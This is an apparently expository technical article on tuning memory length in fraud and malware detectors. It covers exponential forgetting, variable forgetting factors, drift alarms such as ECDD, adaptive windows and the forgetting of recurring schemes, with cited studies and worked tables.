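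Some of the large relative gains may be small in absolute terms, because even a slight improvement is a large relative gain when the original model is barely better than a constant prediction. Over all US advertisers in the week of Black Friday, the score rose by 2.9%. As in the invented example, the average combines gains in volatile weeks with losses in calm ones. The training data ended the day before each test, but a fraud detector with delayed labels can't train on labelled data that recent.

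Zhukov and colleagues suggest using cross-validation to choose the weights in their forest of decision trees, and report that their method is sensitive to all its settings. Jeong and colleagues suggest cross-validation as one way to choose both the decay rate and how to divide the weight among the latest period, the decaying part and the evenly spread part.

### Why the choice is noisy

If a detector misses 28% of 400 frauds in a month, its miss rate for that month has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The average over four such months has a standard error of 1.1 points. In the example, the miss rates for the 90-day and 365-day half-lives differ by one point, or 16 frauds out of 1,600.

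The comparison is more precise than these standard errors suggest, because all the models are tested on the same frauds. If two models disagree about 10% of the frauds, the standard error of the difference between them is 0.8 points. But frauds come in bursts, and if the average burst has five frauds that a model either catches or misses together, the standard error rises to 1.8 points. An operator can estimate the standard error by resampling whole days or bursts from the test data with replacement and recalculating the difference many times. *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* resamples whole recording runs 1,000 times and compares all detectors on the same draws.

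Weeks also differ from each other, as the replay of tree depths on simulated payments in the Fraud Detection Handbook shows. These are the average precisions in four successive validation weeks, with the average over the four weeks after them:

| Tree depth | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Average | Next four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 0.548 | 0.543 | 0.585 | 0.524 | 0.550 | 0.542 |
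| 4 levels | 0.579 | 0.502 | 0.600 | 0.535 | 0.554 | 0.601 |

Trees with three and four levels scored almost the same in the validation weeks, with three levels slightly ahead at 0.573. Over the next four weeks, the three-level tree scored 0.579, and the four-level tree was clearly better, scoring 0.022 higher. An operator who chose a half-life by replaying only four test periods could make an error of similar size.

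Longer test periods contain more frauds but leave fewer periods in the archive. With 100 frauds in a week, the standard error is 4.5 points. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) describes the same problem with malware batches split by date, where small batches show a change sooner but add noise.

Training itself adds more noise. *TabReD* (2024), which presents a set of timestamped industrial datasets, measured how much a model's score varies when only its random starting values change. Scores generally varied more when the test data came from a later period than when the data were shuffled. Training each model several times and averaging the results reduces this noise but takes more computing time.

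Sometimes tuning the decay rate on past data can bring little improvement. *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification and their Robustness Over Time* (2025) compares a model trained on the first 10,000 inspection records with models retrained on each later block of 10,000. Both approaches averaged an F1 of 0.87 over five test blocks, although the model that was never retrained declined slightly in the last two. On one Windows collection in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a detector caught more than 99.8% of malware in each of four months at a false positive rate of 0.1%, so no choice of half-life could have improved the result much.

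The best memory length can also differ between targets of the same detector. *Agent or Human?* (2026) tests detectors of code written by AI coding agents. The study trained them on data from June 2025 up to successive cutoff months and tested them on every later month, giving 105 pairs of training and test periods. The score of a detector trained only on June 2025 fell and later recovered without retraining, so a test in a single month could have given a very misleading estimate of the drift. Extending the training data to later months improved the detection of code by Claude Code but did not clearly improve ROC AUC for Copilot.

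Choosing the lowest of several averages also makes the result look too good, because the lowest is often low partly by chance. If all five half-lives were equally good and their averages had independent standard errors of 1.1 points, the best one would appear 1.3 points better than it is, on average. In practice the errors are correlated, which reduces the effect. To estimate future performance without this bias, an operator should keep a few recent months out of the comparison and test only the chosen half-life on them.

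### The latest month, the horizon and the retraining interval

Choosing a decay rate from the latest test month alone favours short memories if that month comes right after a burst, even though it should resemble the future most. A new scheme fills the test month with frauds that resemble only the newest training data, so a model that gives older data almost no weight does well. In the invented example, a bank that looked only at May would have chosen a 7-day half-life. In August and November it would then have missed 35.5% of frauds on average, compared with 25% for the 90-day half-life, which is 42 more missed frauds a month. A bank that looked only at November would have chosen equal weights. A burst justifies a shorter memory only if the change lasts, and one test month can't show that.

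The result also depends on how long each model stays in use. With a 30-day label delay and monthly retraining, the newest training example is 30 days old when the model goes into service and 60 days old when the bank replaces it, so its average age in service is 45 days. Weekly retraining reduces this to about 34 days. The test period should therefore be as long as the retraining interval. For a bank that retrains monthly, a test that covers only the first week after training would overestimate the model's performance.

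A longer gap between the newest data and the time of use can shorten the best half-life, lengthen it or leave it unchanged. If fraud drifts steadily in one direction, a longer gap calls for a shorter memory, because each extra day of age adds more error when the model is already behind. In the earlier calculation with steady drift, a gap of 30 periods reduces the best half-life from about 9 periods to between 5 and 6. If fraud follows a random walk, the gap raises the error but leaves the best half-life unchanged, since the coming steps are unrelated to any past data. If fraud tends to return to a long-run average, a longer gap calls for a longer memory. For example, suppose that a deviation keeps 90% of its size from one period to the next and that data are plentiful. The latest period should then get 90% of the weight for a forecast one period ahead but only 53% for a forecast six periods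 ahead, with the rest going to the whole archive.

A bank that doesn't know when it will next retrain can test over several future periods and give more weight to the earlier ones. *Incremental Evaluation and Training in Relational Deep Learning* (Peleška and Šír, 2026) gives each example in the i-th period after training a weight proportional to (1 − α)^(i−1). With α = 0 all examples count equally, and as α approaches 1 only the first period counts. With α = 0.2, an example in the third period counts 64% as much as one in the first.

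*Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) reports that retraining less often did not reduce the accuracy of models that each forecast many time series, and that it could save up to 75% of the computing cost. These models don't have opponents who adapt to them, as fraud detectors do, so a fraud team should test the retraining interval by adding it to the replay as a second setting.

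### How much each past period should count

A plain average over test months gives every month the same weight, however old it is. In the invented example, if each month has half the weight of the next, the 365-day half-life does better than the 90-day one, with a weighted average of 26.9% against 27.2%. If each month has 0.8 times the weight of the next, the 90-day half-life still does better, with 27.8% against 28.4%. So an operator choosing how fast to forget training data also has to decide how fast to forget old test results.

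When choosing a decay rate, economic forecasters usually count only the forecast errors after a cutoff, whereas standard programs generally use the full history. *Adaptive forecasting*, by Dalla, Giraitis and Kapetanios, describes a program that picks the forgetting factor for an exponentially weighted average by finding the smallest mean squared forecast error over recent periods, 50 by default. The method comes from Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price (2013), who report in *Adaptive forecasting in the presence of recent and ongoing structural change* that it forecast well on 97 US economic series.

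A fixed cutoff requires a choice of length. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) uses the data to choose how many past periods to include when estimating a model's current error. It applies the same idea to the difference in error between two models, then uses these comparisons in a knockout tournament to select the best of many candidates.

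Yegor Baranovski's *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* keeps all the past periods and weights the test score of each fold. A fold is one round of the replay, in which an analyst trains on h consecutive periods and tests on the m periods that follow. The training examples within each fold count equally.

Baranovski proves an upper limit on the extra loss from choosing among J candidate models in this way, compared with the best candidate for the future. The proof assumes that the distributions of two periods differ by at most L·(time between them)^α, with α between 0 and 1. It measures the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If every period has B independent observations, the limit, in slightly simplified form, is

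Σ wₖ · M(q + uₖ + bₖ + rₖ) + [C/√N + M·√(2 ln(6K/δ)/N)] + M·‖w‖·[√(ln(3J/δ)/(2B)) + √(ln(3/δ)/(2B))]

Here wₖ is the weight of fold k, and the K weights add up to 1. M is the largest possible loss, N = h·B is the number of training examples per fold, and C measures the complexity of the models. The limit holds with probability 1 − δ.

The first term is drift, the sum of four distances: from the future to the latest training window (q), from that window to the fold's test periods (uₖ), from those test periods to the fold's own training window (bₖ), and from the fold's training window to the future (rₖ). Only uₖ and rₖ grow with the age of the fold, so moving weight to recent folds makes this term smaller. The second term is estimation error from the limited training data, and the weights don't affect it. The third term is noise in the test scores. It depends on ‖w‖, the square root of the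 sum of the squared weights, which equals 1 divided by the square root of the effective number of folds. With one fold, ‖w‖ is 1, and with many folds whose weights shrink by a factor of 0.8 from each fold to the next older one, the effective number is 9 and ‖w‖ is one third.

With equal weights and a long history, most folds are so old that their drift reaches its maximum. The limit is then no better than M, which the extra loss can never exceed anyway. More observations per period reduce the noise but not the drift, so the limit is lowest with more weight on recent folds when data are plentiful, and with evenly spread weights when data are scarce.

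The limit can't give actual weights because L and α are unknown. It is also very loose. In Baranovski's applications, the noise terms alone are about 200 times the actual extra loss. Baranovski uses the limit only to predict which way the best weights move.

His simulation has four candidate models, each a regression on a different feature. The most useful feature changes slowly, from the first in the distant past to the fourth in the last ten periods. With a history of 160 periods of ten observations each, every ratio below 1 between the weights of successive folds beat equal weights. The extra loss was U-shaped in this ratio, with its minimum at 0.7 to 0.8, or a half-life of two to three folds. Using only the last fold did worse than these ratios because the analyst sometimes picked the first or second feature by chance. With a ratio of 0.9, the analyst picked the third feature a third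 of the time, because it had been the best in many older folds.

### US earnings and flight delays

Baranovski then tested three weightings on two real records: equal weights, the last fold alone, and a half-life rule that halves a fold's weight each time it ages by one training window. He used windows of five periods, which gives the rule a ratio of 0.87 per period.

The first record covers the hourly wages of US full-time workers from 1975 to 2025. Each of the five candidate models predicts the wage from one characteristic, such as education, sex or age. Sex was the best single predictor until 1982, and education has been the best since 1983. With 2,000 workers a year, an analyst who used the last fold alone followed the change almost at once. The half-life rule took until 1988, and equal weights until 1990. With samples of 100 workers or fewer, the last fold was too noisy, and its extra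 loss was three to four times that of the half-life rule. The table gives the extra loss in thousandths, averaged over 1986 to 2025:

| Ratio between the weights of successive folds | 50 workers a year | 2,000 workers a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (last fold only) | 11.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.87 (half-life rule) | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 (equal weights) | 3.4 | 0.8 |

The loss is about 0.28, so the choice of weights hardly matters with large samples. With 50 workers a year, using only the last fold increases the loss by about 4%.

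The second record covers the arrival delays of US domestic flights in each month from 2010 to 2025. Each candidate predicts the delay from one characteristic, which is the departure hour, airline, origin, destination or day of the week. Departure hour was the best predictor in 137 of the 186 months tested. In the other months another characteristic was slightly better, usually for only a month or two, so an analyst who relies on the last fold often switches to a predictor that is about to lose its lead. With 2,000 flights a month, weighting all past folds equally led to choosing departure hour every time.

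With 250 or more flights a month, weighting the folds equally worked best and using only the last fold worked worst. The last fold did worse even when Baranovski scored each fold on all of its flights, so noise can't fully explain the result. The scores from the newest month favoured the wrong predictor. With 100 flights or fewer, every weighting did badly because each fold had too few flights to train the models with many groups.

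The half-life rule was never the worst of the three on either record. On the flights it came close to the best ratio at 2,000 or more a month, but at 250 a month its extra loss was 2.4 times the best. That is about 2 squared minutes, which is small compared with total losses of 355 to 1,452. The comparison also covers only two records, which Baranovski picked for contrast. He first checked that the best predictor changed in the earnings data, then moved the start of the test from 1990 to 1981 to include the change. He chose the flights to study changes that do not last.

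### What remains open

The best ratio in hindsight was close to 0 for earnings with 2,000 workers a year and close to 1 for flights with at least 250 a month. Baranovski offers no tested method for finding it in advance. He suggests comparing how well each ratio would have done at earlier dates, with a small addition to the noise terms for every ratio on the list.

If an earlier state returns, an old fold may be a better guide than a recent one, but the analyst has to know or estimate the current state. For the flights, Baranovski tried using the calendar to do this, counting only folds tested in the same month of the year. This was hardly better than equal weights without noise, and worse with noise because it used only one fold in twelve. When a predictor other than departure hour led in some month, it led again in the same month a year later only 12% of the time.

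The theory assumes independent observations and a fixed list of candidates. Bursts of fraud violate the first assumption, and search methods that choose each new candidate from earlier scores violate the second. For a bank, the most important restriction is that all candidates train on the same window with equal weights. They may differ in model type or tree depth but not in half-life, so the limit doesn't strictly cover the choice of a decay rate. The same trade-off should apply, but nobody has yet shown how large it is.

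Choosing the ratio by replay also uses up data, because each past date used to test the ratio needs a record of earlier test months. If a bank has 24 monthly test periods and wants at least 12 of them before each decision, it can compare ratios on only 12 decisions.

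## Letting the decay rate change over time

A fixed half-life is too long just after a sudden change and too short in calm periods. In the invented replay, a bank that used the best of the five half-lives in each month would have missed 408 frauds, against 448 with the best fixed one. That gain of 40 frauds is an upper limit, because the bank would have to know the best half-life for each month in advance. In practice, the bank has to infer from its data when to shorten the memory.

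### A forgetting factor for each period

Lai and Bernstein (2023), in *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares*, write the decayed loss with a separate forgetting factor for each step. Applied to a detector, an example from period i has the weight λᵢ₊₁ · λᵢ₊₂ · … · λₜ in period t, and training minimises

Σ (λᵢ₊₁ · λᵢ₊₂ · … · λₜ) · ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

If all the factors are equal, the weight is λ^(t−i), as before. The recursive least-squares algorithm changes only in its second step, which uses the current period's factor: P⁻¹ ← λₜP⁻¹ + xxᵀ.

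Suppose a bank normally uses a factor of 0.992 a day, which is a half-life of about 90 days. If it uses 0.5 on a single day, every older example loses half its weight, as if it had aged about 90 days. Raising the factor to 1 afterwards stops further forgetting but doesn't restore the lost weight. If the low factor was a mistake, the bank can recalculate the weights only if it has kept an archive of past examples, not just running statistics.

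Varying the decay rate goes back at least to a 1981 article on self-tuning regulators by Fortescue, Kershenbaum and Ydstie, which *Convergence and Consistency of Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Rate Forgetting* (2020) cites. Many rules for setting λₜ compare the model's recent errors with the errors that noise alone would produce. *Adaptive Real-Time Numerical Differentiation with Variable-Rate Forgetting and Exponential Resetting* (2023) does this with an F-test, a standard test of whether two variances differ. For example, a rule might divide the variance of the last 20 errors by the variance of the last 200. If nothing had changed, this ratio would exceed about 1.6 only 5% of the time, so a rule based on this test lowers λₜ when the ratio is 2 and leaves λₜ at 1 while the ratio stays below 1.6.

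Cai and de Lamare (2013), in *Low-Complexity Variable Forgetting Factor Techniques for RLS Algorithms in Interference Rejection Applications*, use a simpler rule for wireless receivers. At each step the receiver

1. multiplies the sizes of its last two errors and updates a running average ρ of these products;
2. updates a second quantity, γ ← δ₁γ + δ₂ρ², where δ₁ is close to 1 and δ₂ is small;
3. sets λₜ = 1/(1 + γ), within fixed upper and lower limits.

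Because ρ averages products of successive errors, one large error has little effect unless its neighbours are also large. A lasting rise in error has a much stronger effect, since γ grows with the fourth power of the error size. For example, with δ₁ = 0.99, δ₂ = 0.001 and a typical error of 0.3, the half-life settles at about 860 steps, and doubling the typical error reduces it to 54.

In simulations, this rule did better than earlier ones and needed less computation. But a receiver gets immediate feedback, first from a known training signal and then from its own decisions, while most labels for a fraud detector take weeks to arrive. The rule also shortens the half-life when the data merely become noisier, because it can't distinguish drift from noise. The F-test has the same weakness, but only until the longer record of errors also reflects the extra noise.

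A low factor also speeds up the growth of P for features that stay at zero. Exponential resetting, which Lai and Bernstein include in their framework, replaces the update with P⁻¹ ← λP⁻¹ + (1 − λ)R + xxᵀ, where R is a matrix chosen by the operator. Without new information, P⁻¹ settles at R instead of zero. Their framework also covers covariance resetting, which replaces P with a preset matrix when some criterion is met. The algorithm keeps the current coefficients but treats them as uncertain, so the next examples can change them quickly.

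### An alarm on the error rate

An operator can also leave the model alone until an alarm indicates that something has changed. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, describe such an alarm, called ECDD. It works with any classifier because it uses only the record of right and wrong predictions. When the label of the t-th prediction arrives, the operator

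1. sets X to 1 if the prediction was wrong and to 0 if it was right;
2. updates p, the plain average of every X so far, which estimates the error rate before any change;
3. updates a fast average, Z ← 0.8·Z + 0.2·X;
4. calculates the standard deviation that Z would have without drift, s = √(p(1 − p) · (0.2/1.8) · (1 − 0.8^(2t)));
5. raises an alarm if Z is greater than p + L·s, where L is the control limit.

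Ross and colleagues give the newest result a weight of λ = 0.2, which corresponds to a forgetting factor of 0.8. The fast average therefore has a half-life of about three predictions and an effective sample size of nine.

The control limit L determines the false-alarm rate. The operator chooses an average run length, the average number of predictions between false alarms, and needs the L that produces it. No simple formula gives this L, which also depends on the error rate p. Ross and colleagues therefore simulated many cases in advance and fitted a polynomial in p for each run length, so the operator only has to insert the current p.

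For a run length of 400 and an error rate of 10%, L is about 3.36. After the first few predictions s is 0.1, so the alarm goes off when Z exceeds 0.436. Starting from Z = 0.1, three errors in a row raise Z to 0.28, 0.42 and 0.54, and the third triggers the alarm. The operator then discards the old data and retrains from scratch. One variant adds a warning threshold at half the control limit, and the operator starts saving examples when Z passes it. If an alarm follows, the new model trains on these examples first.

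Ross and colleagues tested ECDD on artificial data in which the two classes swap labels halfway through. The table shows the average accuracy over 10,000 runs on one of these datasets, for a classifier that copies the majority label of the three most similar past examples:

| | Change after 50 of 100 examples | Change after 200 of 400 examples |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 54% | 57% |
| False alarm every 600 predictions | 61% | 73% |
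| False alarm every 100 predictions | 65% | 72% |

The more sensitive alarm helped when the change came early, but a late change left more time for false alarms, each of which threw away good data. This test suits a reset unusually well, because every old example becomes wrong at once. When the labels swapped gradually over 100 examples, ECDD reached 82% on the second artificial dataset, while a method that compares the classifier with one trained on a short window reached 87%. That method's false-alarm rate is hard to control, however. Settings that gave one false alarm per 600 predictions on one dataset gave one per 285 on another.

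On Australian electricity prices, ECDD raised the accuracy of the same classifier from 73% to 88%, and the most sensitive alarm worked best. Ross and colleagues take this as a sign of frequent changes. Another possible explanation is that prices tend to stay above or below their recent average for hours, which would favour any classifier that restarts often and learns mainly from the latest data.

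A bank couldn't use these settings directly. With 200,000 payments a day, a run length of 400 means 500 false alarms a day. A fraud detector's error rate is also so low that a single missed fraud would push Z far above the limit. It would be better to chart only confirmed frauds, setting X to 1 for each one the detector missed, and to use a separate chart for false positives. With 400 frauds a day, one false alarm a year requires a run length of 146,000. Giving the newest result a weight of 0.2 also makes Z too noisy. If the detector normally misses 20% of frauds, Z has to exceed 59% to raise an alarm, even at a run length of 400. With a weight of 0.01, a limit of three standard deviations is 28.5%.

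The label delay is harder to fix. Ross and colleagues assume that each label arrives immediately after the prediction. If most missed frauds come to light only after 30 days, a chart of missed frauds can't show a new scheme until about a month after it starts. Investigators' verdicts arrive sooner but don't help, because they cover only flagged payments and so include no missed frauds.

### Weights in the alarm and weights in the training data

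ECDD uses exponential weights only in the alarm statistic. The classifier gives equal weight to everything since the last reset. The alarm by Pesaranghader and colleagues also weights prediction results, not training examples, so the weights don't affect what the model learns.

An operator can use exponential forgetting in both the detector's training and its drift alarm, but needs a separate half-life for each. A detector might train with a half-life of 90 days while its alarm has a half-life of a few hours. A detector with a short training half-life also recovers quickly from a change by itself, leaving the alarm a smaller rise in error rate to detect.

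### Retraining when the inputs change

An alarm that uses only inputs can run before labels arrive. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, from August 2026, tests three such alarms on 23,190 Android malware samples from the five largest families in a public collection. In each test, a classifier distinguishes a drifting family from a control family, so the five families give 20 ordered pairs. The researchers sorted the drifting family's samples by date and split them into batches of 50, with 30 for training and 20 for testing. They added the same 50 control samples to every batch.

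The experiments compared a model trained once on the first batch, a new model for every batch, and a new model only after an alarm. With four model types and three kinds of alarm, there were 400 experiments: 80 without retraining, 80 with retraining at every batch, and 240 with retraining after an alarm.

- The one-class alarm uses a support vector machine that learns the region where most samples of a batch lie. It goes off if the ratio of samples outside this region to samples inside it changes too much in a later batch.
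- The clustering alarm groups the samples of two successive batches into clusters and measures how well separated the clusters are. It goes off if this measure jumps when the pair moves forward by one batch.
- The third alarm uses maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical test of whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution.

These are the results for the neural network, averaged over the 20 pairs. The families have 92 batches on average, and the numbers of models for the alarms follow from the reported savings of about 65%, 58% and 69%:

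| Retraining | Accuracy | Models trained per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | 1 |
| Every batch | 96.7% | 92 |
| One-class alarm | 94.9% | about 33 |
| Clustering alarm | 94.8% | about 39 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 93.8% | about 29 |

Retraining helped all four model types. With a new model for every batch, the worst average was 93.3%, for the boosted trees of XGBoost, which was higher than the best average without retraining, 84.2% for a support vector machine. The gain varied by malware family, from very large when the spyware Malap drifted against the Trojan Agent to marginal when the adware Airpush drifted against the Trojan Boxer.

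Using the alarms lowered accuracy by two to three points but avoided more than half of the training runs. The study doesn't include a model retrained at every third batch, though, which would need about as many training runs as the one-class alarm. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the alarms come at good times to retrain or whether retraining a third as often on a regular schedule would be enough.

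The reported accuracies are higher than a deployed system would achieve, because the researchers tuned each model on its test samples, which they acknowledge gives an upper bound. They also used results on the test data to choose the alarm settings in the table. The task is to separate two malware families, not malware from harmless apps. Each new model learns from a single batch, so the study can't show whether keeping older data with less weight would have worked better.

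According to Khan and Sadaoui, monitoring inputs is more prone to false alarms than monitoring errors, though it can detect changes that haven't yet affected performance. In the Belgian payment data, a classifier could tell Saturdays from working days, so a sensitive input alarm would go off every weekend even though no payment had become more suspicious. An input alarm could also miss real drift that hardly changes the mix of inputs, as with the two-euro streaming payments.

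### Windows that grow until the data disagree

An adaptive window sets the memory length from the data. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, start with a window containing only the latest example and keep doubling it. Before each doubling, the algorithm takes every model that training could choose and calculates its average loss on the latest r examples and on the latest 2r. It then finds the largest difference between the two averages for any model. If this difference is at most 4·S(r), the window doubles. Otherwise it stays at r. S(r) is an upper limit on the noise in an average over r examples. It shrinks roughly as 1/√r and is larger for more complex models.

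The algorithm decides whether to double its window by comparing two averages, each over at least r examples. It never estimates how far the data have drifted, which would be nearly impossible with a single example from the present. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that its error is within a constant factor of the best bound any window could achieve, even one chosen with the drift known in advance. Earlier theory required a known upper limit on the speed of drift. If nothing has drifted, the algorithm uses at least half of the history and loses almost no accuracy.

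Han and colleagues score every window instead of stopping at the first disagreement. For a window of k periods, they calculate the average, a noise allowance and an estimate of drift. To estimate drift, they take the difference between the window's average and that of each shorter window, subtract both windows' noise allowances, and keep the largest result, or zero if none is positive. They choose the window with the smallest sum of noise allowance and estimated drift.

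Suppose that the share of gift-card purchases among 400 daily frauds jumped from 22% to 40% eight days ago. With a 1% risk of error in each noise allowance, their formulas give these values, in percentage points:

| Window | Gift-card share | Noise allowance | Estimated drift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 40% | 11.5 | 0 | 11.5 |
| 4 days | 39% | 4.9 | 0 | 4.9 |
| 8 days | 40% | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |
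| 11 days | 35% | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 16 days | 31% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |

The method picks 11 days, which includes three days from before the change, so its estimate is five points too low. Its noise allowances are so cautious that it cannot distinguish 40% from 35%. The guarantee by Han and colleagues permits this, since it only keeps the error within about three times the best achievable sum of drift and noise. The doubling method would stop at eight days if the bank allowed a difference of four standard errors, but only because eight is a power of two. An eight-day window has the same effective sample size as a half-life of just under three days, so a bank that prefers exponential weights can convert the window into a half-life.

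These methods assume independent examples. In a burst of related frauds, new data can differ from old data by chance, which makes the window too short. The doubling method also has to find the largest difference over all possible models, which can be as hard as training. Mazzetto and Upfal show how to do this for classification and linear regression. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) calculates the noise limits from the data when estimating how often each category occurs. The list of categories can then change over time, which would suit a company that tracks malware families.

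Han and colleagues use their window to evaluate models, not to train them, but an operator can also use it to vary the decay rate. A bank could keep detectors with half-lives of 7, 30 and 90 days, estimate each one's current error on labelled payments held out from training, and deploy the one with the lowest error. The half-life would then change whenever the bank switched detectors.

### A reset that did not help

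A drop in performance doesn't always mean that the old data are obsolete. *Handling the risk of obsolete information* (Anagnostopoulos, 2013), a talk on joint work with Adams, Hand and Leslie, examines 4,635 credit card accounts, 755 of which defaulted within a year. A simple model that predicts default from home ownership, trained on accounts from May 2008, got worse over the following two years. Restarting it with data from January 2009 gave no advantage. The share of defaults and the mix of applicants had changed, but the probability of default for homeowners and for other applicants showed little lasting change. The old data were therefore still correct, and discarding them only made the estimates noisier.

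Anagnostopoulos therefore recommends watching the model's coefficients instead of its performance. If a model refitted on recent data has much the same coefficients as the old one, there is no need to forget older data. This check is also noisy. With about 30 defaults a month, the coefficients of a logistic regression fitted to short windows moved a good deal, partly by chance.

In the talk, Anagnostopoulos compares sliding windows, resets and forgetting factors, and favours smooth forgetting over sharp cutoffs. A forgetting factor can be set anywhere between a reset and a full refit on all data. He suggests choosing the value that gives the lowest loss on the next, unseen batch of data. This rule could handle outliers, sudden jumps and slow drift, but he warns that the choice can be very noisy. In simulations with regression trees, the error was typically U-shaped in the forgetting factor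 under both slow and fast drift.

With a 90-day half-life and 400 frauds a day, a bank's fraud detector has an effective sample size of about 104,000 frauds. One day after a reset it has 400, and a scheme that supplies a dozen a day is represented by only 12 examples. If the bank instead multiplies all old weights by 0.1, the old data still count as much as 13 days of new data, and new data outweigh them after about two weeks. A false drift alarm then does much less damage, and the model keeps some memory of schemes that may return.

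## What forgetting does to rare and recurring patterns

Some fraud schemes return at regular intervals. Suppose that thieves use stolen cards to buy festival tickets every June, and that each wave lasts a few days and produces m confirmed frauds. If the waves are T days apart and the half-life is h, the frauds from the last wave have shrunk by a factor r = 2^(−T/h) when the next one starts. Those from the wave before have shrunk by r², and so on. Just before the scheme returns, its remaining weight, measured in fresh examples, is

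m · (r + r² + r³ + …) = m · r/(1 − r)

For a scheme with 40 frauds a year, this gives:

| Half-life | Remaining weight, in fresh frauds | Estimated fraud probability |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.009 | 1% |
| 90 days | 2.6 | 61% |
| 180 days | 13 | 75% |
| 365 days | 40 | 78% |

The last column assumes that each wave also contains 10 genuine ticket purchases that look the same, so the correct probability is 80%. Forgetting alone doesn't change this probability, because it shrinks the weights of the frauds and the genuine purchases by the same factor. The estimate falls because regularisation pulls any estimate based on little data towards the overall average. The regularisation in the table is equivalent to adding one imaginary payment with a fraud probability of 0.2%. At a 30-day half-life, that payment has more weight than all the bank's records of the scheme combined.

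Genuine payments that arrive between the waves lower the estimate more. If two genuine purchases a day look like the scheme all year round, the estimate just before the next wave is 2.4% with a 180-day half-life and 0.01% with a 30-day one. Weighting all payments equally gives only 5%, because it averages the quiet months with the busy days. A longer memory is therefore not enough to detect a scheme that resembles everyday payments. The detector also needs a feature that distinguishes the two, such as the time of year.

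To keep a weight of at least k examples, the half-life has to be at least

h = T / log₂(1 + m/k)

For k = 10, a yearly scheme needs a half-life of 42 days if it has 4,000 frauds, 157 days if it has 40, and 321 days if it has 12. In the earlier calculation, the best half-life for tracking the share of gift-card purchases among 400 daily frauds was about three days, so no single half-life suits both tasks.

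### Why the average hides the loss

Suppose a bank has 400 frauds a day, or 146,000 a year, and its detector misses 20% of them. Ten schemes that each return once a year account for 40 frauds apiece. If a shorter half-life makes the detector miss all 400 of these frauds instead of 80, the overall miss rate rises by 0.2 percentage points. If the same change lowers the miss rate on the other frauds by one point, the bank catches about 1,460 more of them. The shorter half-life will therefore come out ahead in a replay that compares average miss rates. That is the right choice if all frauds cost the same, but not if one of the ten schemes empties business accounts. The problem may not show up in the replay if none of its test months includes a returning scheme.

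The operator can measure the loss separately with a test set of old patterns. The measure is recall, the share of bad items that the detector catches, or 1 minus the false negative rate. The operator

1. sorts the confirmed frauds in the archive by scheme and keeps some of each scheme's frauds out of training, in whole bursts;
2. notes, for each training date in the replay, how many days have passed since each scheme last appeared in the training data;
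3. scores the reserved frauds with the model from that date, at the threshold that gives the usual false positive rate on current genuine payments;
4. reports recall for each scheme and for each band of time since the scheme was last seen, such as under 30 days, 30 to 180 days and over 180 days.

If recall is 85% in the first band and 30% in the last, the detector is forgetting, whatever its average recall. With 40 reserved frauds, a recall of 80% has a standard error of six percentage points, so figures for single schemes are rough and the bands are more reliable. The test also covers only the old version of each scheme, so for a more realistic figure, the operator can measure recall in the first week after schemes return from an absence of at least three months.

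Sorting by pattern is easier for malware, which analysts already group into families, but the labels have gaps. *MADAR* (Rahman, Coull and colleagues, 2025) examined EMBER, a public collection of a million Windows files, most of them scanned in 2018. The collection contained 2,899 malware families, plus 11,433 samples with no clear family. Of the 913 families present in January, only 551 appeared in February, along with 425 new ones. The ten most common families also changed from month to month, and only emotet was among them in 11 of the 12 months. A detector with a half-life of a few weeks would have lost much of what it had learned about hundreds of families within the year.

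### Features that stop appearing

Recursive least squares with exponential forgetting becomes oversensitive to a feature that has stopped appearing. Suppose a feature marks festival-ticket purchases, doesn't overlap with the other features, and appears in one wave of 40 payments each year. With a 30-day half-life, the feature's entry in P⁻¹, which measures the accumulated evidence, falls to 0.009 by the next wave, while its coefficient stays the same. The first new ticket purchase then moves the coefficient by 1/(0.009 + 1), or 99%, of the way to whatever value fits that one payment. If that payment is genuine, the model immediately discards almost all of its old estimate. With a 365-day half-life, the same payment would move the coefficient by only 1/41, or 2.4%, of the way.

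Control engineers call this estimator windup, according to *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020). It doesn't occur if the data are persistently exciting, meaning that every stretch of some fixed length contains information about every coefficient. Lai and Bernstein need this condition to prove that the estimation error shrinks to zero. If a scheme returns once a year, the data meet the condition only over stretches of about a year, and a 30-day half-life erases nearly everything in that time.

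### What malware classifiers forget

Researchers have measured forgetting most directly in neural networks updated only on new data. Each update starts from the previous parameters, so the network keeps some memory of the old data, but training on the new data can overwrite it. This loss of earlier learning is called catastrophic forgetting.

Rahman, Wright and Coull (2022), in *On the Limitations of Continual Learning for Malware Classification*, trained a network to tell malware from harmless files, updating it month by month on the 2018 files in EMBER. After each month, they tested it on files from every month so far. Its average accuracy was 93.1%, against 95.9% for a network that they retrained on all the accumulated data. Some of this gap is not due to forgetting, because the retrained network also had more examples from which to learn the current month.

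The gap was far larger when the network had to name the malware family. It started with 50 families and learned five more in each of ten steps, training only on the new families. Its average accuracy was 26.6%, compared with 87.7% when it trained on all the data. This test exaggerates what would happen to a deployed detector. During each step an old family is never the right answer, so the network learns to stop predicting it. A detector that flags malware sees both malicious and harmless files every month, so neither answer disappears from its training data.

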